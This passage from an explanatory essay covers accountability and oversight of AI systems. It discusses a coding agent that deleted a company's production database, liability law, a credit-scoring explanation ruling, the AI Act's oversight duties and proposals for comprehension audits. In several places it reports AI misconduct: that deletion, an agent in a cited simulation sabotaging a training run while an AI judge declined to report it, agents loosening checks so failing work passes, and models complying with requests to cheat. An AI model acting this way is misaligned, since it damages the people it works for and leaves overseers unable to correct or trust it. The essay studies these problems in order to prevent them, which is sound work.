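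One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators for misreading the plant's condition, although its instruments had misled them.

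Crane is the obvious candidate for the role Elish describes in the PocketOS case, since the agent, the token and the missing backup were all his. Blaming him alone would be unfair, because Railway's process steered him towards a token whose power he didn't know about. But he also had power of his own, because he ran the company, chose its tools and could reach a large audience. His post had more than 6.8 million views within days. An employee who had set up the agent on a manager's orders would fit Elish's description much better.

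Much of the blame went to the agent instead. Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI", and the written confession made it easy to present the agent as a culprit who had admitted everything. Medsker and Virmani object to this way of speaking. Engineers call a system "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers use the word for someone who can adopt moral principles and answer for them. When the two meanings are mixed, "the AI did it" is accepted as an explanation and the inquiry ends, although people chose the permissions, the training and the deployment. Unlike a human crumple zone, who suffers unfairly, an agent loses nothing when it takes the blame, and nobody compensates the customers.

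### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that people sometimes have good reason to want a responsibility gap, because some choices are tragic, meaning that every option violates a real moral obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, will fail one of them either way. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by making it and living with the guilt, or by passing it to someone else, who then carries the burden. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, but society would lose that relief if it insisted on blaming a person for each decision.

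The argument is appealing for a doctor who faces such choices repeatedly, but the burden may not disappear, since someone has to decide how the machine ranks patients. Danaher acknowledges this and calls the designer's predicament a "meta-tragedy". He also says that only some responsibility gaps are welcome. A gap in the PocketOS case would not be, because there was no obligation to delete the database and so no painful decision to spare anyone. The gap would only have helped four companies avoid questions about the deletion.

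### No stake in the outcome

A programmer about to delete a database knows they could be fired for a mistake, but an AI agent has no job to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*, meaning that the consequences of an agent's action fall on people and institutions, not on the component that selected the action. Engineers can retrain the model or switch it off afterwards, but fear of that did not restrain it beforehand.

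DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which would hide the problem the scientists need to know about. A scientist who did this knowingly would be risking their career. An agent might foresee the harm to the project and still take the shortcut, because it would not bear the consequences itself.

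The contrast is probably less sharp in practice. Mosier and Skitka's experiment with professional pilots suggests that accountability does not reliably make people careful, and DeBardeleben grants that the pressure on people is often weak. He also raises the simpler objection that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable. Society holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible instead, and it could do the same with AI agents.

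He accepts this, but replies that liability comes after the harm. Liability prevents harm only if the threat of paying leads a company to set up controls before the agent acts. He recommends ordinary controls: narrow permissions, a record of every action, independent approval for risky steps and a way to undo them. A token that could only change web domains would have stopped the PocketOS agent, and a 48-hour delay would have made its mistake harmless. Neither measure requires anyone to understand why the agent deleted the volume.

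Independent approval is harder to arrange if the approver is another AI. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Giving agents something to lose might not help, since a system that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

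### How delegation makes cheating easier

Accountability is also supposed to restrain the person who delegates, but delegation can weaken that restraint. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

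In one study with 597 participants, some people reported their own die rolls and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote a rule for each outcome, such as what to report after rolling a 1. Others chose a set of example reports to train it on, from sets ranging from honest to fully dishonest. A third group only set a goal, using a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

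| Who reported the rolls, and how | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | about 95% |
| A machine following their rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples they chose | about half |
| A machine given only a goal | 12–16% |

The last figure also covers a study of 801 participants, who could choose whether to delegate. The pattern was the same.

To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to state the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. A participant who instead turns a dial towards profit can cheat without stating the lie or thinking about how the machine will earn the money, which it does by making false reports. This is open delegation in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, because the participant leaves the choice of means, in this case dishonest ones, to the machine.

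The dial may exaggerate the effect because the researchers offered "maximise profit" as an ordinary setting, so some participants may have seen it as part of the game and not as cheating. The stakes were also small. Even so, real requests to AI agents often resemble the dial more than the list of rules. For example, a landlord can ask a pricing agent to maximise rent without asking how it does so.

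People who delegate to other people face a second obstacle, because the other person may refuse. In a later set of studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words to either a human or a language model. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than people. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty in the die task, human agents complied about 42% of the time and the models about 93%. In a tax-reporting game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task, which reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

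The experiments measured dishonesty, and Crane asked for nothing improper, so they do not describe his case. Carelessness might work differently, but a similar mechanism is plausible. Someone who asks an agent to fix a login problem does not have to decide which database a deletion command applies to, as they would if they typed the command themselves. The consequence is more worrying for cheating, because if companies could escape responsibility whenever a machine chose the method, they would have a reason to set goals and avoid learning how their agents meet them.

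### What the law provides

California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out the most direct version of that excuse. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. If a rental firm sued in California over the PocketOS deletion, neither PocketOS nor Anthropic could argue that the agent acted on its own. Railway might not need that defence, since it supplied the storage and did not develop or use the agent.

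AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the fault lies with someone else. Matthias's argument can therefore return in a smaller form, as a claim that a particular defendant could not have foreseen a particular kind of harm. In a negligence case, the rental firm would also have to show that someone had been careless. American courts sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if

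B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. For Railway, B was probably small, because it had already built the 48-hour delay for its website. A second backup would have been cheap for PocketOS. Anthropic would have the better defence, because nobody yet knows how to train a model that never takes a drastic step without permission. The contracts between the companies may matter more than any of this, as business software contracts commonly limit what a supplier has to pay.

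The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. In a case like Matthias's learning lift, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product was defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can in some cases escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, unless a member state has removed this defence.

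The directive entered into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. A 1985 directive covers earlier products.

Even then, it would do little for PocketOS, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone in Europe whose agent deleted their private files would have a much better claim. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the agent delete a dissertation and personal data. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn a proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which covered other claims for harm involving AI. Businesses like PocketOS must rely on their contracts and on national law, since Europe's duties of human oversight and explanation apply mainly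 to other uses of AI, such as credit decisions.

In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026). As of 4 December 2026, the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

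In a case like PocketOS's, Anthropic would be liable under this clause, even though it knew the least about the token and the missing backup. Developers would then have a strong reason to train models that stop and ask, and victims would not have to trace the fault through four companies. But Railway would have less reason to add its 48-hour delay, and Crane less reason to keep a second backup, unless the developer could recover part of the cost from them. The result would also depend on who counts as a third party. The rental firms probably would, because they had never dealt with Anthropic, but PocketOS might not, because it had chosen to use the model.

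## A credit refusal and the legal right to an explanation

Liability law compensates people after something has gone wrong. Someone a company has just turned down usually wants to know why first, because without a reason they can't tell whether they have grounds to complain. European law gives them a right to an explanation when a machine made the decision, and a dispute over a phone contract tested how far that right goes.

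### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court records call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her. The company had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that these details did not let her understand how the score was produced.

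That ruling was final, but D&B told CK nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that the company had already done enough. She sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check D&B's explanation.

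The Vienna court had good reason to want something CK could check. The score D&B had shown her indicated very good credit, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to afford €10 a month. D&B may have explained a different result from the one the operator used.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which paused it until it had decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, the Court ruled in the SCHUFA case that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Otherwise, a credit agency could say that it had made no decision, and the company that made the decision would not know how the score was calculated.

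In February 2025, the Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the score D&B had shown her, D&B had to explain the difference too. The Court also held that a company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain.

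However, a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The explanation is meant to help people use their other rights under the GDPR, including the rights to give their side of the story and contest the decision, and a formula may not help them do either.

Suppose a phone operator turns away anyone whose estimated chance of not paying is above 10%, and calculates that chance as

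p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 1.2n + 0.9c + 0.3m.

Here n is 1 if the customer applied between midnight and 5 a.m., and c is 1 if they typed their name without capital letters. Otherwise, each is 0. The number of times they have moved home in the past three years is m. Eva, an invented customer, applied at 3 a.m., typed her name in lower case and has moved once. For her, z is −1.6 and p is about 16.8%, so the operator refuses.

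The formula contains everything that determined the result, but most customers could not use it to work out what had counted against them. The Court suggested a simpler explanation, which is to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result:

| If Eva had… | Estimated chance of not paying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| changed nothing | 16.8% | refused |
| applied during the day | 5.7% | accepted |
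| typed her name with capitals | 7.6% | accepted |
| not moved home | 13.0% | refused |

The table is faithful because each row comes from the formula, and anyone can read it. A statistician checking the operator's work would still prefer the formula, and the ruling does not stop a company from supplying both.

### Factors that make no sense to the applicant

Eva now knows exactly which facts lowered her score and by how much, but she may be as baffled as before. She can't see why the time of day or a missing capital letter should have anything to do with paying a phone bill.

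In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too complex for a person to follow, like those of the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. It is *nonintuitive* if a person can follow the rules but can't find a sensible reason for the relationships they rely on. For example, anyone could see that Burrell's spam filter counted the word "our" as a sign of spam, but not why it should.

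Making a model simpler or publishing its rules solves only the first problem. Since the 1970s, for example, American credit law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but the official commentary says that they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived somewhere for too long or not long enough.

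Factors as odd as Eva's can help predict whether real customers will pay. Tobias Berg and colleagues studied purchases from a German online shop and found that customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were less likely to pay. Such a factor can improve predictions even if nobody knows why it works, and finding patterns like this is one of the main reasons to use machine learning. If lenders could use only factors that seemed sensible to them, they might refuse more people who would have repaid.

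But unless Eva is told the reason for the pattern, she can't argue that it doesn't apply to her. Suppose 1,000 people applied at night and 120 of them did not pay. Perhaps many of those 120 were short of money and applying in a hurry. The 1,000 also included 200 nurses and other night workers who applied after a shift, and only 8 of them failed to pay. The operator is right that the average risk for night-time applicants is 12%, but it is 4% for night workers and 14% for everyone else. If the operator told Eva that it treats night-time applications as a sign of urgent money trouble, she could reply that she is a nurse. If it told her only that the hour counted against her, she might not realise that her job matters.

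She could also apply again in the afternoon, and the operator would accept her even though her ability to pay had not changed. So an explanation can help an applicant get the contract without giving any evidence that the rule is fair. Companies have a legitimate worry about disclosing such a factor, because customers who know about it can change their behaviour until it no longer predicts anything.

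Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document the reasons for their choices in building a model, including which data they used and what they tested. In Eva's case, such a record might show whether anyone had checked the night-time rule on people who work nights. It would probably be more useful to a regulator than to her, since few customers could judge it. Selbst and Barocas also warn against trusting a rule just because someone can tell a good story about it, the mistake surgeons made with radical mastectomies.

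The Court's ruling does not clearly give Eva a right to the reason. It relies on guidelines under which companies should explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. Because of the "or", a company could argue that listing the criteria is enough, and her table lists them.

### Who gets to see the trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court does this by weighing the rights of both sides in each case, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment*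 (2025).

This division of work is sensible because customers need an account they can understand, while an authority can examine the formula and check that the account is true. Even a clear explanation in plain language would not have let CK check for herself whether D&B was describing the calculation it had really used.

It is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the federal court and the ruling from Luxembourg, and her dispute then went back to Vienna, still unsettled. Hardly anyone would go to so much trouble over €10 a month. The data protection authority can demand access to a company's data without waiting for a customer to sue, and one inspection of a scoring formula could benefit everyone the formula scores.

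### Duties under the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employee reads a score and clicks "refuse", the company may argue that a person made the decision. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers many decisions of this kind. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

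| Rule | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role in a decision, and the main elements of the decision, to an affected person who asks |

Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it.

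These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists one group of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. It also includes systems that select job applicants, mark exams, price life and health insurance, or help courts apply the law to the facts of a case. A second group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database is in neither group when it does ordinary programming.

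Article 86 covers the systems in Annex III, apart from those that control infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 may also leave a gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed under the GDPR, because it concerns a decision "taken by the deployer". If a credit agency runs the AI system and sells the score to a phone operator, the agency uses the system but the operator takes the decision, so each might tell the customer to ask the other.

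The oversight duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would include a pneumonia detector sold as a medical device. The regulation also weakened companies' existing duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

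The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to provisions without their own date. Article 86 has none, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation is already in force. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended act also exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank could cite either the postponement or the exemption to claim that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

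Even if the right applies, many people won't know they can use it. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but that duty doesn't begin until December 2027.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He thinks the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe enough to use and let the agencies and vendors responsible for those systems shift the blame to the employee at the end of the process, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

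Some evidence on people checking machines supports him. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after learning about it.

Time is another obstacle. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops were small and studied what overseers need rather than how many errors they miss, but many real jobs allow as little time.

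Giving overseers an explanation may not help either. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. An employee at Eva's phone operator who read "high risk because of night-time application" might just become more confident in refusing her. Later work found better results when the explanation gave people something to check, such as a source or a comparable example.

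### Judges and risk scores

Judges should be well suited to overseeing an algorithm because they are experts, have the authority to reject its advice and are used to giving reasons. Courts in parts of the United States give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how such scores were used in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, who reoffend more often. This leniency may have been justified, because the score measures only risk, while courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less to blame.

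Other departures from the scores are much harder to defend. Lumbroso reports that Virginia's judges used their discretion differently by race when defendants had identical scores. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode a recommendation against cash bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In these cases, the power to override a system, which Article 14 treats as a safeguard, let the judges' own bias affect the result.

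Lumbroso adds that nobody could see the pattern in Virginia by looking at individual cases, because judges did not have to record their reasons for these choices in a form that others could assess. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same score, and judges go below the recommended sentence for 40 of the white defendants and 25 of the Black ones. Each of those 65 decisions might look reasonable by itself. The difference appears only when someone counts them, which a judge cannot do from the courtroom.

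This evidence supports Green's view that adding a person does not guarantee a better decision. It supports less strongly the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, because the judges were using the score as one input in sentencing and nobody had asked them to check it for errors. A court that followed the score without a judge would also have lost the leniency for young people, which many would regard as the judge's most valuable contribution.

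### When oversight can work

Defenders of the AI Act can reply to Green that Article 14 requires *effective* human oversight, not just the presence of a person, so evidence that nobody can oversee a system effectively would count against allowing it on the market. This reply is good in principle, but the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, since only biometric systems among those in Annex III may need an outside assessment. A provider has little reason to run an experiment that might show its overseers missing most of the errors.

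They can also say oversight is only one of the safeguards. The act has separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and the quality of training data. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical measures. Like Green, they warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

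The right to contest a decision is a more practical defence, because complaints help a reviewer find errors. Suppose an operator refuses 10,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. An employee who rechecks every refusal will find one error in every 100 cases. If 500 people complain, including 60 of those wrongly refused, 12% of the cases the reviewer sees contain an error. The reviewer also learns facts the system didn't have, such as that Eva works nights. But the 40 wrongly refused applicants who didn't complain stay refused, and they may be the ones who understood the explanation least.

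Faas and colleagues summarise the conditions that Sterz and others set for an effective overseer. The person must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. All four are necessary, and an employee at Eva's operator could fail every one. The screen might show "refuse" with no reason and no way to override it. By the end of a long shift, the employee might be too tired to think about the decision, and a bonus for speed would discourage them from trying.

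Article 26 covers the first two conditions fairly well, since it requires competence, training and authority, but it is vaguer about the others. A company could satisfy its wording by giving a well-trained employee the authority to reverse any refusal but only 15 seconds to consider each one. The workshop participants preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses, which would make better use of the same time.

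The evidence from Virginia suggests that even these conditions are not enough for some problems. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. One person checks individual results as they appear, others look for patterns across many results and redesign the system if necessary, and compliance staff make sure the organisation follows the law. At Eva's operator, an employee could reverse her refusal. An analyst could notice that employees were reversing far more refusals for nurses than for other applicants, and get someone to fix the rule.

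Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A company could measure this by giving overseers old cases whose outcomes it already knows, then comparing the errors they correct with the right answers they change to wrong ones. Green wants government agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit it to public review. It seems reasonable to require the same of a company that calls human oversight a safeguard in its credit decisions, though it would be excessive for a system that recommends films.

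## Proposals to make people show that they understand AI work

A company can test its overseers on old cases because it knows the right answers. No one has such answers for code that an agent has just written, so several proposals from 2026 focus instead on whether the people responsible for the work understand it.

Lumbroso argues that much of what passes for keeping a "human in the loop" is "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". At a checkpoint, a person only has to approve or reject something. When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, for example, the developer can click "allow" without knowing what the command does. Lumbroso calls an approval a rubber stamp if the person would have approved the output regardless of what it contained. A quick approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, since the approver may have read and considered the agent's reasons, but the click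 alone doesn't show whether they did.

Anthropic reported that as of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

Lumbroso would require agents to record, with every important choice, the condition that would have reversed it. For example, an agent that keeps the newer of two versions of a file might record that the older one refers to a part of the program that no longer exists. A reader can check this, and can predict that the agent would have kept the older version if that part were still there. Lumbroso proposes testing these records by changing one fact in the task, asking a reader to predict the agent's new choice from the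 record, and then running the same model on the changed task.

Nobody has run this test yet, and Lumbroso's experience shows how easily the rule can become a formality. In a check of ten recorded conditions, all ten described how hard the decision would be to reverse instead of what would justify reversing it. Even a good record shows only how the agent chooses, and the person who approved the choice may never have read the record.

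### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning people directly in a *comprehension audit*, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The audit is meant for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and it tests how well a team understands its work, not the quality of the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside scrutiny for AI companies. Auditors would first spend time inside a company learning how its systems fit together, and Bodkin and colleagues say the second level would already give them enough access to do this over a period of months. Auditors at that level could interview staff about how the company works, but would not test what the staff understand.

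The auditors then choose a *contribution*, a meaningful piece of work such as a change to how the company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions. It may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much AI did. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a fall in review comments per line.

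They prepare without telling the team, then schedule a meeting with too little notice for anyone to make up for missing knowledge. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company must treat the contribution as if it had failed until the meeting happens.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or produce an answer. No one has to know everything, but someone must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The team must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time.

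The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| No more than the field as a whole knows | Why a trained model behaves as it does |

The last row makes the audit feasible, because a team that trains a neural network has to explain the training program but not the network's weights, which nobody can fully explain.

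A team passes if all its answers are adequate. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap is in a less critical area or arose because a colleague left. It fails if it has even one critical gap.

After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, including for internal use. Work resumes once the team has shown the auditors that it now understands what it had missed. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

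### Two invented audits

Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit. To show how the grading would work, Bodkin and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable, write two fictional examples, which they then edited.

In the first case, a five-person team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program. Every change was reviewed and all the tests passed. The team describes the design well and explains why the program combines accuracy, a check for new faults and a safety measure into one score. An auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early. The team leader says the program excludes that run. The auditor asks to see where it does this, and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in each missing score with the median of the completed runs.

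A version that never took the safety test could therefore get a middling safety score and beat versions that did take it. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, so the team fails. A fixed list of questions about the design would not have revealed the problem.

In the second example, a benchmark score changes by six points, and an engineer runs the test again on a different machine with a new random seed. The second result looks normal, so the engineer reports only that one, but can't justify leaving out the first. Bodkin and colleagues count this as an error of scientific judgement. The team still passes, with recommendations, because the engineer can explain what happened and recognises the weakness when questioned.

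A pass therefore doesn't mean that the work is sound. It also seems hard to tell poor judgement from poor understanding here. The engineer had believed that the second run showed the reported numbers were safe, and another auditor could reasonably call that a failure to understand the analysis.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen ones all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

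P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a just over 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

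Seventeen audits a quarter would thus be good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose. They would be much less reliable at detecting rarer failures. A company where 5% of contributions would fail has a 42% chance of passing all 17 audits. It also has a 58% chance of failing at least one, so a single failure doesn't establish that the problem is widespread. Bodkin and colleagues treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely, and they recommend using warning signs to choose which contributions to audit when failures are rare.

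They suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not stop any work. Two full-time auditors would do about two audits a week for three months. If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 audits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The auditors would grade separately, with a target of agreeing at least 90% of the time. Their rate of agreement would show whether cases like the engineer's are too ambiguous to grade.

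Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was too weak to find the gaps. The auditors could get some idea by also asking a few people questions about another team's work, which those people ought to fail to answer.

### Three other proposals

Other researchers propose changing how people work every day instead of examining a few of them each quarter. In the earlier example of an open-ended coding task, a developer has an agent rewrite the rules for which employees may see which customer records.

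Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *cognitive integrity threshold*, the minimum understanding that someone in a given role needs for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to find errors hidden by fluent text, reconstruct the reasoning without AI when time is short, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one does not make up for being bad at another. The developer wouldn't need to write the code from memory, but would need to know what must always be true of it and how it could fail.

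Before the agent starts, the developer would write down the main assumptions and limits, for example that only the claims department may open medical records. Occasionally, the developer would also have to find a planted bug without using AI. Similarly, a doctor would review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors.

Lin and colleagues say that if people can't meet the threshold, their employer can change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can meet it. They think an employer shouldn't hold people responsible for work that it has left them unable to check. This principle is useful, but the threshold is vague. Lin and colleagues say that oversight tends to collapse suddenly below it, because AI hides gaps in people's understanding until something unusual happens. They provide no measurements of where that point lies, and the experiments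 on skill loss did not test for it, so an employer would have to choose its own pass mark.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using AI for long periods wears down the skills and attention that oversight needs. Its proposals mostly aim to protect those abilities. A developer would write down their own view of the access rules before seeing the agent's. The agent would then present all the related changes together instead of interrupting for approval at every step. Before a risky change, the screen might show a question about what assumption the developer's approval depends on. The developer would also take enforced breaks and do some tasks without AI, and someone who gains nothing from the release would give the final approval.

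The employer could also plant errors in the work under review and give a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training. It could track whether people are spending less time on each review while approving just as much work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data in performance reviews. Measuring review time also gives people a reason to leave a page open longer without reading it.

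They also predict that careless reviewing could do harm beyond the company where it happens, though they have not observed this. A tired reviewer may accept any confident, easy-to-skim summary. If the AI company treats such approvals as successes when it trains its next model, the model may learn to write summaries that tired people accept.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* proposes treating human understanding as a goal in itself, even where people no longer improve the result. For example, if automated checks have cleared a change to a company's access rules, the company can put it into use immediately. The developer then spends part of the afternoon reconstructing the change in a separate copy of the program and trying out alternatives. Before making the next design decision, the developer has to show that they understand the current version, perhaps by predicting what would happen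 if the company added a new department.

This is one of five patterns that the paper describes. The others are:

- building a simpler model to explain a complex one;
- exploring different goals separately before anyone adopts them;
- giving engineers, managers and the public different explanations based on the same evidence;
- testing a team's understanding before it takes over a system.

A new team usually receives documents or an AI-written summary. Under the last of these proposals, it would also have to explain the system's limits, name the open questions and know whom to ask about them.

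Learning after the release avoids delaying it, but the paper recognises that a busy company may keep postponing the learning. The paper analyses only two hypothetical cases, though some people already work in a similar way. The developer Geoffrey Litt, for example, has agents write explanations of code with quizzes, but nobody has measured how much people learn from them.

None of these three proposals automatically stops work when someone fails to understand it, so they are easier to adopt than comprehension audits but also easier to ignore under a deadline.

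### Cost and speed

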